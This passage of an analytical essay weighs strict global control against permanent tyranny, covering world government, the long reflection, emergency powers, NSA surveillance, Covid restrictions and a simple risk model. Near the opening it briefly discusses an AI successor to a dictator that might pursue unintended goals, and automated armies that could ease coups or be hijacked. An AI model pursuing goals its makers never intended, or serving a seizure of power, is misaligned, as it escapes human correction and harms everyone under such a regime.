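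The method is the same copying and correction that might make machines reliable guardians. The majority of copies overrules any that differ. If there were 21 copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in a year, at least 11 would have to be corrupted in the same year to outvote the rest. The chance of that is about one in 30 quadrillion.

But the dictator has to give the system the right instructions, and nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI reliably pursue its makers' goals. If that problem remains unsolved, the AI that succeeds him might turn against his regime or pursue something he never intended, which could be just as bad for everyone else. Solving the problem would remove that danger but also make permanent dictatorship easier.

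AI could also help somebody seize power in a democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, because a plotter would need fewer people to cooperate. An enemy who hacked into such an army might gain control of it. A company or country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping regulation in its favour. In the extreme case, one person could end up with almost all the world's power.

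*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and predicts that the concentration of power through AI infrastructure will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that people will be permanently disempowered. Anyone who predicts this also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. That seems right. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why correction might fail once a regime controls nearly everything, but the steps leading to that control are much less certain, because courts, voters, rival companies and other countries could still intervene.

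A democracy that built a large monitoring system to prevent a catastrophe might give a future authoritarian government many of the tools it needed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of regime and finds that the features which enable authoritarianism do not correspond neatly to the type of government. These features include joined-up data about the whole population, too much reliance on automation and gaps in oversight, and they don't require very advanced AI.

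### A government without rivals

A world government might do lasting harm even if no tyrant captured it. Separate countries try different policies, and each can see how well the others' policies work. Caplan points out that countries also have to treat people reasonably well, or lose workers and investment to their neighbours. Under a world government, everyone would have the same policy. If it were bad, there would be nothing to compare it with, and officials whose careers depended on the government would have good reason to keep quiet.

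That silence has proved dangerous in totalitarian states. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan thinks people in such regimes are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. He grants that these regimes can be very effective once their leaders take a problem seriously. Stalin, for example, developed nuclear weapons remarkably quickly.

Whether having many separate governments makes the world safer depends on how far a mistake can spread. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of adopting a ruinous policy. If the damage stays within each country, the chance that all ten are ruined is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten if a single government decides for everybody. But if one country's mistake can ruin all of them, as a laboratory's release of a deadly germ might, the chance that at least one country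 makes that mistake is 65 per cent, and a single government is much safer. A world government could therefore protect people from engineered pandemics while exposing them all to a disastrous economic or social policy.

The economist Robin Hanson has long worried that strict control could do lasting harm. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he lists three things a world government might do: decay, choose collective suicide, or forbid people to settle the rest of the universe. None of these seems an immediate concern to him, because existing forms of government become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and he thinks a world government based on them would probably not last long.

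His greater fear is that somebody will find a form of government good enough to run the world. He has in mind futarchy, his own invention, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. A futarchy that aimed to spread civilisation to the stars might be exactly what humanity needs. But if its goal were the wrong one, such as preserving itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy, its competence would make the harm worse. It might suppress every rival while the population slowly and comfortably dwindled to nothing.

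### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that once humanity has achieved existential security, it should spend a long period working out what is worth doing before it starts irreversible projects such as colonising other star systems. The world would have to avoid permanent mistakes throughout this period, which he calls the long reflection. He suggests that it last centuries or more, while other philosophers have proposed tens of thousands or even a million years. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to popularise the idea, has imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years.

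Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (quoted at length in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*), objected to a long reflection because irreversible change is normal. Small choices by millions of people add up, and within a few decades they often produce changes that are extremely hard to undo. Governments don't order most of these changes, and to prevent them for centuries a government would have to control far more of life than it would to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it for ever.

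A simple calculation supports Hanson's point about consensus. If ten groups all had to agree to end the reflection, and each had an independent even chance of agreeing, a proposal to end it would pass about once in a thousand attempts. If all ten instead had to agree to continue, the reflection would almost certainly end at the first vote. Its founders would therefore have to risk either trapping their descendants in the reflection or letting them end it too early.

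Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that humanity might have to make the most important decisions before the reflection began. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, but whether to have one is the sort of question the reflection is meant to answer. People might also need to enhance their intelligence or lengthen their lives, which raises the same problem. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Long reflection* mentions a related criticism, that it makes little sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages if reducing risk nearly always closes off some options.

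Stocker also thinks people would be tempted to break the agreement. Whoever reached other star systems first might gain an enormous advantage, so anyone who expected a rival to leave would want to leave sooner. He argues that only authoritarian institutions could stop them, and that those institutions would have to keep doing so for hundreds of generations, even though those generations would be better off giving up.

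One defender of the long reflection, in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, argues that it would need much less control if it allowed many changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbade only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another participant replies that almost anything except extinction can be reversed if people are willing to spend enough resources on it. A reflection that forbade only extinction would hardly be oppressive, but the gradual changes that Hanson describes could still settle the future before it ended.

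Others say that Hanson compares the long reflection with an unrealistic alternative, in which humanity carries on as it always has. If nobody acts, AI might destroy humanity or competition might reduce everyone to bare subsistence. Those dangers are a reason to control some technologies now, but they are a weak defence of Ord's proposal, since his reflection would begin only after they were over. Defenders also point out that societies changed far more slowly for most of human history than in the last few centuries, so people can evidently live with slow change. But those earlier societies didn't need a global authority to hold them back, because they didn't know how to change faster.

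### Bans that block protection

Strict control can also leave people exposed to danger for longer. If an authority bans a field of research because someone might use it to make a weapon, nobody develops the defence that the same research would have led to. Some people break the ban or already have the weapon, so the danger remains and the authority has to keep the ban in place. The world also stays just as vulnerable to other threats that the research might have helped with, such as natural pandemics.

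A ban like this can look successful for decades. Suppose it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 0.2 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent, but also prevents scientists from developing a defence that would have cut the risk to 0.01 per cent a year after 50 years. Over the first 50 years, the ban reduces the total risk from nearly 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The total risk is the same under both policies after about 105 years, by which time the officials who imposed the ban would all be dead. Over 200 years, it is 18 per cent with the ban and 11 per cent without it.

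A government might also prefer stagnation for its own reasons. Caplan observes that a ruler who wants to stay in power will find it easier to "avoid all change" than to avoid only the changes that threaten him. With no foreign competitors, he would lose little by doing so. Stagnation could still do his subjects great harm, because in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it leaves the hazard unchanged.

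None of this applies to a ban with well-chosen exceptions. Since smallpox was eradicated, the World Health Organization has allowed only two laboratories to keep the virus, but it has let them use it to test vaccines and drugs. This seems a sensible compromise between safety and research. It works partly because experts already knew what the virus could do and what protection they needed. Good exceptions would be much harder to write for a technology nobody understood, because its most useful applications might be ones nobody had thought of.

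### When warnings do the damage

Response risk is the danger that comes from how people react to a threat. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise it in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study existential risk. A warning can convince the public or a government that ordinary politics is too slow. The government then takes exceptional powers, or rushes to build a weapon before its enemies can, and the powers or the weapon remain even if the warning was wrong.

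Nuclear weapons are a good example. In 1939 Szilard helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning was reasonable and helped start the American nuclear programme. Germany never came close to having a bomb, but the United States built one, and the world has lived with the danger ever since. Somebody would probably have invented the bomb anyway, though perhaps not during a war.

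Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. The Communists saw such a danger in private property, and the Nazis in the decline of the "Aryan race". He fears that exaggerated predictions of doom will become the excuse for a world government. He accepts that a small chance of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without drastic action, but he thinks the twentieth century shows that people underrate moderation and doing nothing. That lesson comes mostly from poverty and similar problems, where waiting was not fatal, so it is less helpful for a danger that might kill everyone the first time it happens.

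Response risk also adds up across warnings. If governments reacted to 20 alarms in a century with a crackdown, and each crackdown had a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming permanent, the total risk of permanent tyranny would be almost 10 per cent, even if 19 of the alarms were false. Someone who judged each crackdown separately might approve all of them, because a 0.5 per cent risk seems small beside the danger at the time.

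Cremer and Kemp want scholars of existential risk to be open about their moral and factual assumptions, use a wider range of methods, and make their judgements more democratic. This might stop a small group with unusual values from frightening governments into doing what it wants. But it wouldn't help in Caplan's scenario, where fear is widespread and the public demands a crackdown.

### Why a permanent tyranny may be unlikely

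According to 80,000 Hours, control turns into permanent tyranny only if a totalitarian regime emerges, dominates much or all of the world, and then entrenches itself against every future rival and rebellion. No regime has come close. The organisation estimated a 25 per cent chance that this century's technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplied together, these give an overall chance of about 0.3 per cent.

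Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent is much higher than this one, but it covers a thousand years. Spread evenly, it comes to only 0.5 per cent per century. He would presumably give an even lower figure for this century, since he expects world government to emerge slowly.

The second of 80,000 Hours' numbers seems too low, because somebody would very probably try entrenchment if it became possible. Rulers have often wanted to last for ever. Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, and North Korea's founder received blood transfusions from young people in the hope of living longer. Raising the second number to 90 per cent takes the total to about 1.1 per cent. The third number, the chance of success, matters even more, since raising it from 5 to 50 per cent would multiply the total by ten.

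80,000 Hours says it is very unsure of all three estimates, and that the last is low partly because it expects people to resist. Other countries would have a strong interest in stopping a would-be world dictator, and NATO members spent almost $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023. Citizens could also use new technology to resist, as dissidents in the Soviet bloc once used photocopiers and fax machines. But this is reassuring only if the resistance happens, and a global authority with a monopoly on advanced weapons would prevent much of it.

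Public dislike of world government is another obstacle, at least for now. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* notes that younger voters in the United States and Europe are less nationalistic than their elders, and that some influential people are becoming more open to world government. Caplan also expects nationalism to weaken, though he points out that countries have recently been more likely to split up than to merge.

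Milder dictatorships may be a more likely danger than totalitarian ones. Caplan says that authoritarian governments, which demand obedience but leave people's private lives mostly alone, have been quite durable. Many provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials can travel abroad without losing faith in the system. His argument that changes of leader and comparisons with other countries weaken regimes applies to them only weakly, and his 5 per cent estimate doesn't include them. A permanent authoritarian government would be much less cruel than a totalitarian one, but it could still prevent people from ever choosing a better future.

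Effective control may not require a world government. The countries that protected the ozone layer kept their own parliaments, courts and armies, and Caplan notes that countries can trade freely without uniting politically. 80,000 Hours recommends working out which dangers need global action and which individual states can handle. Keeping control at the national level would preserve the foreign rivals and free neighbours that Caplan regards as the main protection against lasting tyranny. But national control would not be enough against Bostrom's hypothetical germ, which could kill billions after a single release.

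## What have past emergency measures led to?

Governments declare emergencies often enough for researchers to study what happens afterwards. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) count at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. About 90 per cent of national constitutions contain rules for one, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. A declaration usually shifts power from parliament and the courts to the executive, and lets the executive restrict rights such as free movement and assembly.

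### Do emergencies weaken democracy?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared states of emergency with changes in the quality of democracy in 60 countries from 1974 to 2016. It measured democracy with data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research institute that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. Democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one.

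This figure compares two risks without giving the size of either. If 4 per cent of democracies began to decline in ordinary times, 7 per cent would do so under an emergency. The estimate also depends on how the researchers did the analysis. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney described an earlier version of their work and put the increase at 59 per cent.

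The earlier version covered 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. When a decline coincided with a state of emergency, democracy went on to collapse 86 per cent of the time. But some of the 54 cases were sudden breakdowns such as military coups, in which soldiers had already seized power and had little need for an emergency decree to end democracy.

After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed over 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The emergency formally ended two years later, but parliament then put several of the powers into ordinary law. Erdoğan had already been increasing his control over the courts and the press for years before the coup, though, so Turkish democracy might have declined even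 without the emergency.

Leaders who already want more power may be the most likely to declare emergencies, which could produce Lührmann and Rooney's result even if emergencies did no harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 democracies have such a leader. Democracy declines in 40 per cent of these countries whether or not they declare an emergency, and 80 of them declare one. In the other 900, democracy declines in 5 per cent either way, and 360 declare an emergency. Democracy would then decline in about 11 per cent of the countries with an emergency and 6 per cent of those without, making decline roughly 80 per cent more common in countries with an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney allowed for factors such as economic development and inequality, but nobody has a good measure of a leader's intentions.

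It helps to separate emergencies by cause, because a president can provoke some kinds, such as riots, but not natural disasters. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) studied 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and found that freedom of expression and civil society activity improved after natural disasters, though only for a short time. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico, for example, public anger at official incompetence eventually forced the ruling party to recognise opposition groups. The study also found that democracy declined after emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, did not change after those over terrorist attacks, and improved on most measures after those over natural disasters.

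Democracy suffered after emergencies declared over political conflict, but not after those declared over floods. This suggests that the conflict, or a leader's response to it, matters more than the declaration itself. But flood emergencies may be a weaker test of whether declarations do harm, since a government has less excuse to arrest its opponents during a flood than during an uprising.

Many leaders break their own constitution's rules when they declare an emergency. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali's *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 declarations and classed 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more common under autocrats than in democracies. This is also consistent with the view that the leader matters more than the legal device.

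A series of disasters seems more dangerous to democracy than a single one. In *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience*, Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2024) studied nearly 100 democracies from 1970 to 2021 and found that repeated floods, droughts and similar shocks made democratic decline more likely, especially where governments had less capacity to help the victims. They attribute this effect to prolonged emergencies and the repression of protests. They treat disasters as largely independent of the kind of government a country has. But poor government could explain both the disasters and the decline, because a flood is more likely to become a disaster where the government has prepared badly.

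Emergency powers seem most dangerous when held by a leader who already wants to escape democratic limits. That is only moderately reassuring, because a country that needs such powers for a long time cannot guarantee who will hold them. If one leader in twenty would abuse them, and leaders changed every eight years, the chance of at least one abuser within a century would be nearly half.

### Do emergency powers save lives?

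Data on natural disasters in 122 countries from 1990 to 2011 show no sign that a temporary loss of freedom saves lives, which might have made it worth accepting. Each constitution was scored on how much power the executive gains in an emergency, including powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the press. After adjustments for the number of people affected, national income and type of government, more people died in countries whose constitutions granted more power. The link was strongest for the power to suspend basic rights.

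The link between sweeping executive powers and deaths was much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. Powers that nobody invoked are unlikely to have caused deaths, so misuse may not explain the link. Constitutions that grant such powers may instead be more common in countries with unsafe buildings or corrupt relief agencies.

### Bulk telephone records

Some of the most extensive controls have not required a state of emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not their content. The agency kept them for five years so that analysts could trace who had been in contact with a suspected terrorist. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed soon after the attacks.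 The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a secret court order.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, published a review of the programme. The Board had access to classified documents and looked closely at a handful of investigations that had used the records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also concluded that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme. According to the website Free Government Information, the Board recommended that the government end bulk collection, and two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented.

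A review group appointed by President Obama had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. It found that the information from the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could easily have obtained it in time with ordinary court orders.

Counting successful investigations may understate the programme's value. If a search of the records showed that a foreign plotter had no contacts in the United States, investigators could concentrate on other leads. A terrorist might also avoid the telephone for fear of surveillance, and nobody would record that as a success. Outsiders also could not check the classified evidence. But the programme had been running for over twelve years, and officials had strong reason to show the Board their best cases.

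A year after the report, Common Dreams (2015) noted that the Board's recommendation to end the programme was still "not implemented", although legislation was under discussion. Congress passed a law in June 2015 that ended bulk collection that November. Telephone companies kept the records instead, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request particular ones. The agency had abandoned this narrower system by 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in 2020.

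The programme achieved very little, yet it lasted about fourteen years, most of them before the public knew about it. Democratic institutions eventually ended it, but only after somebody broke the law to reveal it. This is evidence against the hope that officials will voluntarily give up a surveillance system once they find that it doesn't work.

In July 2014 the Board reviewed another surveillance programme, which collected the communications of particular foreigners outside the United States, and found it valuable. The comparison suggests that watching suspects is more useful than watching everyone. It is weaker evidence about Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, because telephone records cannot show what somebody is building at home, whereas live video might.

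*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively suggests that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and poisoning politics. Formal emergency powers seem less important, though the evidence for any of these effects is thin. Emergency powers can also contribute to the growth of the state by becoming permanent. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later, but only after parliament had moved several of the powers into ordinary law.

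### Covid-19

The pandemic led governments worldwide to restrict people's lives at almost the same time. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) used V-Dem data to examine how 144 countries responded between March and December 2020. Research assistants looked for seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including discriminatory rules, police brutality, emergency measures without an end date and restrictions on the press. They did not count lockdowns or postponed elections as violations in themselves, because international law lets governments restrict some rights in an emergency if the measures are necessary and proportionate.

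Only 14 of the countries had no violations. Ninety committed major violations of press freedom, and 51 imposed emergency measures without a time limit. Autocracies tended to do worse, but many democracies had violations too.

Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between the overall severity of the violations and the number of deaths that countries reported, after accounting for health spending, the age of the population and other factors. Police brutality was associated with more reported deaths, possibly because it made people more likely to defy the rules, but police may also have used more violence where people were already defying them. Restrictions on the press were associated with fewer reported deaths, perhaps because they made it easier for governments to hide deaths.

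The main weakness of this comparison is that death counts are unreliable. Edgell and colleagues therefore repeated it with excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level, and again found no clear link with the overall severity of violations. But those figures covered only 63 countries, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Violations were also associated with more deaths from July to September 2020 and fewer from October to December, so opposite effects may have cancelled out over the whole period.

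The study provides little evidence about whether lockdowns worked, because a government could impose a strict one without censoring journalists or beating people. Edgell and colleagues cite research from Africa in which tighter limits on movement reduced infections. A reader could reasonably accept that some restrictions saved lives and still doubt that the abuses did.

*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that excess mortality was lower in more democratic countries. Some people had expected autocracies to handle the pandemic better because they could act quickly and ignore opposition. Democracy itself may not explain the difference, since democracies also tend to be richer and to have better hospitals.

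Many governments relaxed their controls fairly soon. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2020, violations became less severe in 55 countries, became more severe in 14 and did not change in 66. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) found that the decline continued into 2021, although violations remained common in the Middle East, North Africa, Asia and the Pacific. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. Most of the delays came in the first few months.

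Governments can formally notify other countries that they are suspending some of their obligations under human rights treaties. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that most governments did not use this procedure to commit more abuses. But governments that give notice may already take their obligations seriously. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of earlier research, found disagreement about whether the pandemic had worsened existing democratic decline. One study in the review found a lower risk of decline where the rule of law was stronger.

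V-Dem's figures on the pandemic end in mid-2021, so they don't show which powers governments later gave up. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after it passed. But in May 2022, when Hungary's pandemic emergency was about to expire, its government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Hungary's democracy had been declining rapidly since 2010, so the pandemic did not start the decline.

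International bodies can also gain emergency powers, and sometimes lose them. *To tier or not to tier* describes how this happened at the World Health Organization (WHO). After the SARS outbreak of 2003, member states made the WHO's emergency powers a permanent part of international health law. Many people thought it overreacted to swine flu in 2009, and after later reforms, national measures no longer depended on its global alert levels. After Covid-19, members gave it a new power to declare a "pandemic emergency". The WHO still has little power to compel countries, so its history is a poor guide to how a global authority with that power would act.

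### How far the evidence carries to a larger danger

None of these measures dealt with a threat to civilisation. Most were national, and many responded to emergencies that had an obvious end. Floodwater goes down, and people can see when a pandemic is fading. But instructions for making a devastating weapon at home would remain dangerous for as long as anyone had a copy, so the controls would have no natural end. The countries that suffered one disaster after another, and the NSA's long search for terrorists, are closer to that situation than a single earthquake is, and they are among the more discouraging cases.

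The cases also don't provide a direct estimate of the risk of permanent tyranny. None of the 853 declarations that Bjørnskov and colleagues examined led to a world government that nobody could overthrow, but a national emergency could hardly have done so. Hungarians and Turks could still read foreign newspapers and move abroad. Snowden gave his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and later settled in Russia, beyond the reach of American prosecutors. If every country belonged to the same surveillance system, a whistleblower would have no country to flee to.

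A greater danger would also change what counts as success. A telephone programme that never prevents an attack wastes money and privacy, but a system with only a small chance of preventing billions of deaths might be worth having. People might also be more willing to obey restrictions if they understood that civilisation was at stake. Some emergency measures could therefore be justified despite the poor results of past ones.

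It would be much harder to find out whether surveillance worked against global catastrophes than against terrorism. Terrorist plots are fairly common, so the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could examine real investigations. If surveillance cut the annual risk of a global catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of twenty years without one would rise from 82 per cent to 90 per cent. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore give the public almost no evidence of whether the surveillance was necessary, although officials would probably take credit for them.

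## How should catastrophe and tyranny be weighed against each other?

Strict control makes humanity safer only if it prevents more lasting harm than it causes. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a world government with the powers Bostrom describes would fail this test. He leaves aside the misery of living under constant surveillance because he wants to persuade people who think existential risk outweighs everything else.

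### Tabarrok's case against a world government

Tabarrok points out that states carried out most of the human actions that have come anywhere near Bostrom's threshold of killing 15 per cent of humanity, from the Mongol conquests to the purges and famines of the Soviet Union and Communist China. Many of the worst took place within one country's borders, so a world government would not have prevented them simply by ending wars between countries.

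A world government could suppress dangerous inventions only while it stayed in power, so it would have to put its own survival first. Tabarrok thinks at least 15 per cent of the population would strongly resent such a government, and killing them would itself be a global catastrophe. The government would also have reason to block harmless inventions that might make new groups rich enough to challenge it, as merchants and industrialists once challenged Europe's landowners.

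Even a government that sincerely wanted to protect humanity might do these things. If a religious movement or a small ruling group took control of the government, it could use the same powers for its own ends, and no other state could stop it. A government with the power to prevent a disaster might also fail to use that power. Tabarrok points out that nearly every country pays wasteful farm subsidies, because a small group gains a lot from them and everybody else loses a little.

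The government would also need dangerous technology of its own. In Bostrom's version, AI analyses recordings of everyone on Earth, and the government might have a nuclear arsenal to deter rebels. Tabarrok expects such a government to look for more weapons like these to keep its lead, while preventing anyone else from developing defences. He concludes that existential risk would probably rise.

His historical evidence is weaker than it seems. States have done most of the killing partly because only they had the means, and the vulnerable world hypothesis is about a future in which individuals have the means too. His point about incentives is stronger because it applies whatever the danger is.

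Commenters on Tabarrok's essay objected that he was attacking a recommendation Bostrom had never made, since Bostrom offers only one consideration among several. Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording was sloppy but said the distinction did not affect his argument. Bostrom assumes that control would reduce the danger from new technology and leaves open whether this would justify the drawbacks. Tabarrok doubts that control would reduce the danger at all.

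Another commenter suggested that the world might need unusually strong controls only until a time of perils has passed. Tabarrok answered that this would work only if people had a reliable way to take those powers back. But he accepts that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies might reduce risk, so his argument is mainly against the full Panopticon.

### Can faster research replace control?

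Tabarrok would rather rely on faster and broader research. He compares dangerous inventions to poisons that have antidotes, as an engineered germ might have a vaccine. If scientists explore many fields at once, the antidote is more likely to arrive before or with the danger. If it arrives later, faster progress shortens the wait.

Exploring many fields at once may bring little benefit. Suppose 100 inventions remain, including one weapon and its antidote. If they arrive one at a time in random order, the weapon has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before the antidote. That chance falls only to about 45 per cent if they arrive ten at a time, and to about 25 per cent if they arrive fifty at a time.

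A commenter also pointed out that an antidote has to be distributed as well as discovered. Somebody might need to release a germ only once, but a vaccine might have to reach billions of people. Tabarrok replied that by an antidote he meant something cheap and effective enough to counter the weapon if both arrived together. This makes his claim true by definition, but it leaves open whether every weapon has such an antidote. He thinks it almost certain that every weapon does, because humanity has made perhaps 500 million inventions without a catastrophe, but those inventions may not include a defence against a weapon that could cause one.

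In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that there is no defense against some recipes for ruin. If there were a cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it. He thinks this example is implausible and worries more about tiny machines that copy themselves without limit. Nielsen gives intuitions rather than a proof, but if he is right about even one technology, faster research would only bring the catastrophe sooner.

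### A model of the trade-off

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the two risks might combine. Let *c* be the amount of control, from 0 for none to 1 for a worldwide Panopticon. The risk of catastrophe is 0.20·e^(−3*c*), and the risk of permanent tyranny is 0.10·*c*. If we assume for simplicity that the two never happen together, the total risk is their sum.

With no control, the total is 20 per cent, all of it from catastrophe. With full control it is 11 per cent, nearly all of it from tyranny. The total is lowest, at about 9.3 per cent, when *c* is near 0.6.

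The best policy lies between the extremes because the first controls reduce the risk of catastrophe the most. Raising *c* from 0 to 0.1 adds one point of tyranny, as does raising it from 0.9 to 1, but the first step cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points and the second by only a third of a point.

Even the best policy in this model leaves a substantial risk. If humanity faced the same choice every century and always chose the best amount of control, it would have only a 38 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries without a catastrophe or a permanent tyranny. Making the world safe would also require a better kind of control, one that prevented more catastrophes for each unit of tyranny risk.

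The best amount of control also depends on how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. If tyranny is half as bad, the best *c* rises to about 0.83, and society accepts a greater risk of tyranny to reduce the risk of extinction. If tyranny is twice as bad because people would suffer so much under it, the best *c* falls to about 0.37.

| Assumption | Best *c* | Risk of catastrophe | Risk of tyranny |
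|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.60 | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Tyranny is half as bad as extinction | 0.83 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as extinction | 0.37 | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Full control carries a 25% risk of tyranny | 0.29 | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Full control carries a 60% risk of tyranny | 0 | 20% | 0% |

The 25 per cent in the table matches Caplan's guess for a world reduced to a single country. If the tyranny coefficient (0.10 in the basic model) is 0.60 or more, no control is best, because even the first small measure adds at least as much risk as it removes. If the coefficient is below about 0.03, full control is best.

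Tabarrok doubts that control would work, so he could reject it without thinking tyranny especially likely. Suppose a full Panopticon reduced the risk of catastrophe only from 20 to 17 per cent, with the same diminishing returns. Then no amount of control would be worth having, even at the original 10 per cent risk of tyranny.

The risk of catastrophe without control matters just as much. If it were about 3 per cent or less, the best amount of control in the model would again be none. Two people could therefore agree about everything else in the model and still disagree about whether to have any control, if one accepted the superforecasters' 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and the other accepted Ord's one in six.

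The model's assumption that the first controls do the most good may also be wrong. Policing would achieve little against Bostrom's germ, for example, until it was almost perfect. Suppose the risk of catastrophe were 0.20 × (1 − *c*⁴), which barely falls until *c* is high. The total would then be 20 per cent with no control, 24 per cent at *c* = 0.5 and 10 per cent with full control. The halfway level would be worse than either extreme because it would create a risk of tyranny while preventing hardly any catastrophes.

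### When a disaster brings the crackdown

In the basic model, catastrophe and tyranny are alternatives, but a catastrophe with survivors could also lead to tyranny. Frightened people might accept controls they would have rejected a month earlier, and the government might never lift them.

Much smaller shocks have had this effect. On 27 February 1933 a fire destroyed the main chamber of the German parliament. The next day a presidential decree suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and it stayed in force until the Nazis lost the war. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1 about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks killed almost 3,000 people, and a disaster at Bostrom's threshold would kill roughly 400,000 times as many.

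A larger disaster would not necessarily lead to a proportionately worse crackdown. Hitler was already chancellor in 1933 and wanted an excuse for one. Rydén and colleagues found no decline in democracy after emergencies over terrorist attacks or natural disasters. A disaster that killed a billion people might also leave governments too weak to watch anyone, at least at first. It could still produce many local tyrannies, and one of them might later conquer the others.

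If 30 per cent of catastrophes also end in permanent tyranny, and this counts as an extra loss, preventing a catastrophe is worth 1.3 times as much, so the best *c* rises from 0.60 to about 0.68. More control at first reduces the risk of tyranny, from 6 per cent with no control (all of it from catastrophes) to about 5.3 per cent when *c* is 0.2. The risk then rises, passing 6 per cent again when *c* is about 0.44.

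In this version, somebody who cared only about avoiding tyranny would still want some control, as long as more than a sixth of catastrophes end in tyranny. But the same person would stop at *c* = 0.2, far short of 0.68, so the argument supports moderate early precautions much better than it supports a Panopticon.

Early precautions have another advantage that the model leaves out. Before a disaster, legislators have time to argue about safeguards and courts to review them. Afterwards, a government may adopt whatever powers are easiest to obtain. But a government usually has to issue a warning to justify early precautions, and a warning, even a false one, can cause a crackdown too.

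### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle turns the saying "better safe than sorry" into a rule for regulators. Germany adopted an early version in its environmental policy in the 1970s, and by 2003 variations of it appeared in at least 14 international documents. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

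The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts mild versions of the principle like this one. People buy smoke alarms without proof that there will be a fire. He criticizes a stronger version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Under this version, anyone who wants to do something new is also expected to prove that it is safe.

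Sunstein objects that the strong principle forbids every choice, including doing nothing, when each carries a risk. If a government tests new medicines for longer, it protects patients from harmful drugs but lets others die while they wait for useful ones. If it bans nuclear power, it avoids reactor accidents but may burn more coal, so the strong principle forbids both the reactors and the ban.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice because people notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to consider one problem at a time. Surveillance may therefore seem cautious to someone who has just read about engineered germs and reckless to someone who has just read about Stalin.

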